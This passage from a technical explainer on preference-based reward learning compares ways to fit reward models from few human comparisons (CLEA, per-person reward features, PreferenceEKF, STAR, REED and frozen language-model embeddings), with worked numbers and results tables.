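where $d$ is the squared distance between the features of two clips and $\alpha$ is a margin. If $d(A,P)$ is 0.5, $d(A,N)$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once $N$ is at least 0.1 further from $A$ than $P$ is. None of this uses up any comparisons.

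Dennler and colleagues then froze the encoder and recruited 42 new participants, who each ranked five clips ten times. A ranking of five clips contains ten comparisons, so each person supplied 100, about 70 for training and 30 for testing. The researchers trained a separate small network as each person's reward model, using 128 features from the frozen encoder as input. In an appendix, they compared this with training the encoder and the small network together from random weights, using the raw clips and that person's answers.

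| Type of clip | Accuracy with frozen CLEA features | Accuracy with the whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| Sound | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Head movement | 97.1% | 56.9% |

The frozen features in this table come from a version of CLEA that also trains the encoder to reconstruct each clip. On head movements, the fully trained network did little better than guessing, which Dennler and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

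Another of their results changes how the last row should be interpreted, because on head movements, a frozen encoder with random weights tied with CLEA for the highest accuracy. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from not training the encoder on 70 answers, and little from what it had learned through CLEA. On videos and sounds, the learned features did beat the random ones.

All of these accuracies may be too high, because some test comparisons probably included clips that the model had seen in training. The fifth and tenth rankings reused clips that had won earlier rankings, and the ten comparisons from each ranking share the same five clips.

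The small network on top of the features was nonlinear, with two layers of 256 units. It had about 99,000 parameters, nearly as many as the bridge network's convolution layers, yet it learned from 70 answers. This is further evidence that parameter count alone is a poor guide to how many comparisons a model needs.

Dennler and colleagues also fitted linear models to the features. They used the features of each person's favourite clip as a stand-in for that person's true weights, and measured the cosine between these and the fitted weights, averaged over a run of 100 comparisons. With eight features per clip, the best version of CLEA scored 0.32 on videos, 0.44 on sounds and 0.28 on head movements. Features from large networks pretrained on video or audio scored 0.13, 0.27 and 0.05. Cosines in different feature spaces are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a large pretrained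 network doesn't automatically provide features in which a person's preferences are close to linear.

CLEA needs a group of people who have already explored the same kind of behaviour. Dennler and colleagues warn that people who know a robot well may explore less, because they have already found what they like. CLEA would also be hard to apply to the bridge, because someone would first have to browse hundreds of structures.

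### Fitting 32 weights to one new person

Comparisons from other people are another source of features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that people judge a chatbot's responses by the same features but weight them differently. The reward for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h\cdot\phi_\theta(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a response, and $\phi_\theta$ is a language model that outputs $d$ features.

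Training has two stages. In the first, many raters compare responses, and the program fits the shared network $\phi_\theta$ together with a separate weight vector for each rater. In the second, a new person compares a few responses, and the program freezes $\phi_\theta$ and fits only that person's weights. The second stage is the same logistic regression used to fit a linear reward model with hand-made features.

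The experiments used Gemma 1.1 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and a training set of 60,829 pairs of responses. Synthetic raters chose the response they preferred in each pair. Every rater either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible raters. The reward model had no access to these properties and learned 32 features of its own. After ten comparisons from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices correctly. Thirty comparisons were enough for it to adapt well, and more improved it only slightly.

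Ten answers can't determine 32 weights, but 70% is about the accuracy a simple method would reach if it had the 13 true properties and they varied independently. For each comparison, the method subtracts the properties of the rejected response from those of the preferred one, then adds up the ten differences to estimate the weights. These weights would have a cosine of about 0.59 with the rater's own, which corresponds to predicting about 70% of new answers. The learned features therefore seem to have lost little compared with the true ones. This is only a rough check, because properties of real text are correlated and the raters in a population may have similar tastes.

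The ten answers are cheap because the first stage was expensive. Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to spend the comparisons in that stage. Suppose $m$ raters give $n$ answers each. For a fixed reward model and many raters, the gap between its average loss on their answers and its average loss on new people's answers is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\Big(\frac{v_{\text{within}}}{n} + v_{\text{between}}\Big)}.$$

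Here $v_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies between one person's answers, and $v_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between people. More answers per rater shrink only the $v_{\text{within}}$ term. If $v_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04 and $v_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01, then 600 raters with 10 answers each give a bound 2.7 times smaller than 60 raters with 100 answers each, although both groups answer 6,000 comparisons in total.

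Real people may disagree in less orderly ways than these synthetic raters. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues simulated users with eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on the preferences of a different group of people. They learned features from all but one and adapted to the last with 50 answers. In most cases, the method matched or significantly beat a model that treated all users alike. The test kept only the comparisons on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so it favoured methods that can adapt.

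A single teacher with a new task has no raters for the first stage to learn from, so the method is useful only if someone has already collected comparisons on similar tasks.

### Searching in 200 directions

Another approach keeps every layer of the network trainable but lets training move the parameters in only a limited number of directions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this with a method called PreferenceEKF. Its reward network has two layers of 64 units, or about 5,400 parameters if the state consists of 17 measurements. Training can move these parameters in only 200 directions.

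1. Train the whole network on eight comparisons for 420 gradient steps. Discard the first 20 steps and save the parameters at every second step after that, for a total of 200 snapshots.
2. Use a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract 200 directions from the snapshots. From here on, every candidate network has parameters $\theta = \theta_* + Az$, where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers.
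3. Represent the uncertainty about $z$ by a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance of 0.07 in each direction.
4. Draw 100 networks from this distribution and use them to choose a pair of segments from a pool of 150,000.
5. Ask the teacher about the pair, update the distribution, and return to step 4 until the teacher has answered 60 comparisons.

The choice in step 4 maximises the information gain, which is the number of bits the answer is expected to provide about the parameters. It equals the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Suppose half of the 100 networks give the first segment a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, but each network has only 0.29 bits, so the information gain is 0.71 bits. If every network gives it 50%, the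 answer is just as unpredictable, but the information gain is zero because neither answer would favour any network over the others.

The update in step 5 is an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted probability of the answer $y=1$, $H$ the gradient of that probability with respect to $z$, $\Sigma$ the current covariance of $z$, and $V$ the assumed noise in an answer. Then

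$$K = \frac{\Sigma H^\top}{H\Sigma H^\top + V}, \qquad \bar z \leftarrow \bar z + K(y-\hat y), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - KH\Sigma,$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean of the distribution. Take a single direction with variance 0.07, noise 0.07, a prediction of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.5. The gain $K$ is 0.4. If the answer is 1, the mean moves by $0.4\times 0.5 = 0.2$, and the variance falls from 0.07 to 0.056. A surprising answer moves the mean further, and a direction that earlier answers have already settled moves less.

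The filter repeats the calculation five times for each answer, because the gradient changes as the mean moves, and then does not use that answer again. The covariance has 40,000 entries in the subspace, but would have about 29 million for the full network.

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of measuring a network's uncertainty on 12 datasets of simulated robots, a robotic hand and mazes, using 12 random seeds for each. A synthetic teacher gave the wrong answer in roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons. PreferenceEKF learned significantly faster than an ensemble of five networks and was about five times quicker to run.

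In a separate test with three seeds, Zhou and Biyik varied the number of networks. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method gave to the teacher's answer on new comparisons. A coin flip would score 50%.

| Number of networks | PreferenceEKF | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 46% |
| 100 | 77% | 73% | 49% |

Dropout trains a single network and switches off random units to obtain different predictions. A much larger ensemble closed most of the gap with PreferenceEKF but required far more computation.

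The closest competitor trained the whole network by gradient descent and then represented the uncertainty only in its last layer. It was about as accurate as PreferenceEKF (p = 0.064 for the difference), but an average run took 13 hours instead of 12 minutes. The 200 directions therefore mainly saved time compared with this method. PreferenceEKF was not significantly better with chosen pairs than with random ones, and El Amrani found the same for disagreement queries on the bridge. The ensemble, however, clearly benefited from chosen pairs.

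The study did not test PreferenceEKF against a linear reward model. A linear model would have been an informative baseline on the HalfCheetah datasets, since McKinney and colleagues describe that robot's true reward as essentially linear. The study shows that PreferenceEKF is a good way to train a network on 60 comparisons, but it doesn't show that a network was needed.

The researchers trained the final policies with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The reward models differed clearly in how well they predicted answers, but they all led to policies of similar quality, about as good as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

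This may partly be because offline learning can succeed with a poor reward. The algorithm in this study trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. If every reward is zero, all actions get the same weight and the agent just imitates the recordings, which works well when they come from an expert. Zhou and Biyik therefore also trained policies with all rewards set to zero, and report that on most tasks these policies mark the lower end of the performance range. On a dataset where zero-reward policies do nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, a good policy is almost no evidence of a good reward model. A bridge agent that starts with no successful episodes to imitate is a much harder test.

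PreferenceEKF is sensitive to its three noise settings. With a large initial variance and little assumed noise, the reward model improves for a few answers and then gets steadily worse. With the opposite combination, it hardly learns. Someone with only 60 answers has little data for tuning these settings. When crowd workers replaced the synthetic teacher, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and choosing the questions did not help any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had conflicting preferences, which a single normal distribution around one network can't represent.

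The method can be combined with pretrained features. For tasks with camera images, the researchers fine-tuned an image network pretrained on photographs with 150 comparisons, froze it, and ran the filter in 500 directions of the small reward network on top. This worked about as well as an ensemble. The image tasks needed nearly 20 times as many initial comparisons as the tasks without images, which is another sign that most of the difficulty for a network like the bridge CNN is in interpreting the image.

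### A limit on how confident the model can become

Two simpler remedies leave the network as it is and change its training. The first deals with the loss that has no minimum, which pushes a network's rewards to become more and more extreme. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, prevent this by smoothing the labels. An answer of 1 becomes $1-\varepsilon$, and an answer of 0 becomes $\varepsilon$. For a single comparison, the loss then has its minimum where the preferred segment leads by

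$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 4.6, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 2.2. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This limits the penalty for a confident mistake, but the loss on an answer that the model gets right keeps falling however large the lead becomes.

Smoothing also fixes the slow convergence in the earlier example with two features, one for a finished bridge and one for distance. With the ordinary loss, the ratio of the two weights was converging to 10 but had reached only 7.5 after 100 million steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minimum is at weights of 2.2 and 22, and gradient descent reaches a ratio of 10 within 10,000 steps. The faster fit is no more correct, because the ratio of 10 still comes from the method's tendency to produce equal leads and not from the answers.

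This becomes a problem when some comparisons are more one-sided than others. For example, a finished bridge should beat an immediate collapse by far more than one failed attempt beats another. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss on a comparison rises from 0.33 at a lead of 2.2 to 0.51 at a lead of 5, so training reduces large leads even when they are correct. Bai and colleagues found that very large values of $\varepsilon$ introduced this kind of bias. They also found that the best value was larger for tasks with fewer comparisons, as we would expect if the smoothing mainly prevents overfitting.

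The second half of their method regularises the agent. An agent usually picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Errors in a learned reward make this worse. Bai and colleagues train a second, more cautious estimate that relies only on actions the agent has taken, and penalise the policy for moving far from the behaviour this estimate favours. On a simulated running robot, their agent overestimated its future reward by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

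They tested the two parts separately on three tasks, with five runs each. A synthetic teacher answered 100 comparisons for the first two tasks and 4,000 for the third.

| Task | Both parts | Without smoothing | Without the cautious estimate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Opening a window (success) | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (success) | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

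Both parts helped on every task, and removing the cautious estimate hurt performance more than removing the smoothing. When an agent fails with a learned reward, a better reward model is therefore not necessarily the only remedy. In a demonstration without a true reward, people taught a simulated one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had needed 900, though nobody has measured the two backflips on a common scale.

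Bai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and gave the reward networks positions and velocities. They leave camera images to future work, so their results don't show whether smoothing would help a network that learns from images. Smoothing would be easy to try on the bridge CNN, since it changes one line of the loss.

### Episodes that nobody has judged

An agent generates far more experience than a person can judge. Fifty comparisons of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps. In the experiments in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), some agents took 9,000 steps before they started to learn the task. An ordinary reward model is not trained on most of this experience.

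Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED, trains the reward model's encoder on every step the agent has stored. The encoder turns the state and action into a list of features. A linear layer computes the reward from these features, and a second output predicts the features of the next state. Before each batch of questions, the program trains the encoder on this prediction task, then fits the reward to the comparisons. To predict the next state's features, the encoder has to represent how actions change the state, so actions with similar outcomes should get similar features. This leaves less to learn from the comparisons. Fitting the reward can still adjust the encoder, whereas CLEA keeps its encoder frozen.

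The table shows each agent's return as a fraction of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten seeds. The baseline, PEBBLE, is a widely used method that learns from comparisons and builds on soft actor-critic.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
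| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

With 50 comparisons, REED at least doubled performance on all three tasks. On two-legged walking and running, the benefit was much smaller with 500 comparisons, as one would expect if unlabelled data mainly makes up for missing answers.

The improvement was less consistent when Metcalf and colleagues changed the algorithm that trains the policy. With PrefPPO, REED raised the score for two-legged walking from 0.51 to 0.58 at 50 comparisons but lowered the score for running from 0.50 to 0.47. Tasks in which a robot arm handles objects were also harder. With 2,500 comparisons, REED raised the score for pressing a button from 0.37 to 0.49, and with 10,000 it made no difference.

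One of the two versions of REED failed completely on the robot-arm tasks. It trains the encoder only to make the predicted features match the actual ones. The encoder can do this by giving every state the same features, which makes the next state perfectly predictable but the features useless. The version in the table avoids this because it also trains the encoder to distinguish the true next state from other states. Anyone who adds such a task should check that the features still vary between states.

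On the bridge, the prediction target could be more specific. The simulator already determines whether each new block causes a collapse or completes a bridge, so it can label every block the agent places without human input. The CNN could learn to predict these two outcomes from the grid and the chosen action, then learn from the comparisons how much each outcome matters. Early in training, the data would contain many collapses and few successes, but the CNN could learn about stability from up to 300,000 blocks instead of a few hundred episodes. El Amrani did not try this. The method would use some of the knowledge that went into the linear model's features, so it is possible only when someone can name the relevant outcomes.

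### Which layers of a language model to train

The usual reward model for a chatbot is a pretrained language model with a linear layer on top, so it already has the structure that these methods are designed to create. The remaining choice is which layers to train.

Training all of a neural reward model's parameters can take many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on comparisons labeled by a larger reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

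The threshold of 2,000 comes from 2022 models and data and may differ for current ones. The test behind it is still worth repeating on the bridge network, because comparing the effect of extra training passes with that of extra answers would show directly which of the two the network lacked.

At the other extreme, we can freeze the whole language model and train only the last layer. The model then processes each response just once, and we can store its final internal representation, a list of numbers called an embedding, and reuse it for every later fit. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trained small reward models on stored embeddings, which let them run more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. Stored embeddings also make it practical for a small project to repeat a fit with many seeds and settings.

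A linear layer on top of a frozen language model has many more weights to learn than a linear model with six features. Gemma 2B's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so the layer has 2,048 weights and can fit almost any set of answers to 400 comparisons. The fit therefore needs a penalty on large weights, which reduces its effective dimension, and we can tell whether the layer has learned anything only by testing it on held-out answers.

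The embeddings also have to contain what the particular person cares about. Barreto and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary reward model on the pooled answers of all their raters, without rater identities, and then refitting its last layer to ten answers from each new person. The refitted model did no better than the ordinary reward model without adaptation. A likely reason is that opposite tastes cancel out in the pooled answers. If half of the raters like long responses and half dislike them, length does not help to predict the average choice, so training does not lead the network to keep length in its last layer.

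More flexible heads did worse. Barreto and colleagues froze the language model and added networks with three or five hidden layers of 32 units, followed by weights for each person. With ten answers from a new person, these heads performed poorly, probably because they had too many parameters to adjust. A much larger head learned well in the CLEA experiment, but participants there each supplied about 70 comparisons instead of ten, and they judged short clips from a limited database rather than text on any subject.

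Barreto and colleagues also gave the ten answers to two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, as examples in the prompt. Both predicted the person's other choices no better than chance. Several generations of models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about what prompting can do now. Trying a current model before training anything takes almost no time or money.

None of these competing methods trained the whole language model on one person's ten answers, so the experiment doesn't directly compare a frozen model with full fine-tuning. The closest comparison is in the CLEA study, where training the encoder lowered accuracy on all three types of clip. But that encoder started from random weights, while a pretrained encoder starts with much better weights and may need only small changes.

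Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is one option between these extremes. It keeps the original weights and adds a correction to each layer that is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a rank-8 correction has 32,768 parameters instead of 4.2 million. This is the same idea as PreferenceEKF's 200 directions, applied to each layer separately. Zhou and Biyik propose combining the two, but say it is unclear whether their method would work for reward models of that size.

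With a few hundred comparisons, it makes sense to start with a penalised linear layer on stored embeddings and measure its accuracy by cross-validation. Poor accuracy may mean that there are too few comparisons or that the embeddings lack the right information. If accuracy on held-out comparisons is still rising as the training set grows from 200 to 400 comparisons, collecting more for the same linear layer should help. If it has levelled off, it is worth trying embeddings from another layer or model, or a low-rank LoRA correction, and keeping the change only if it predicts held-out comparisons better.
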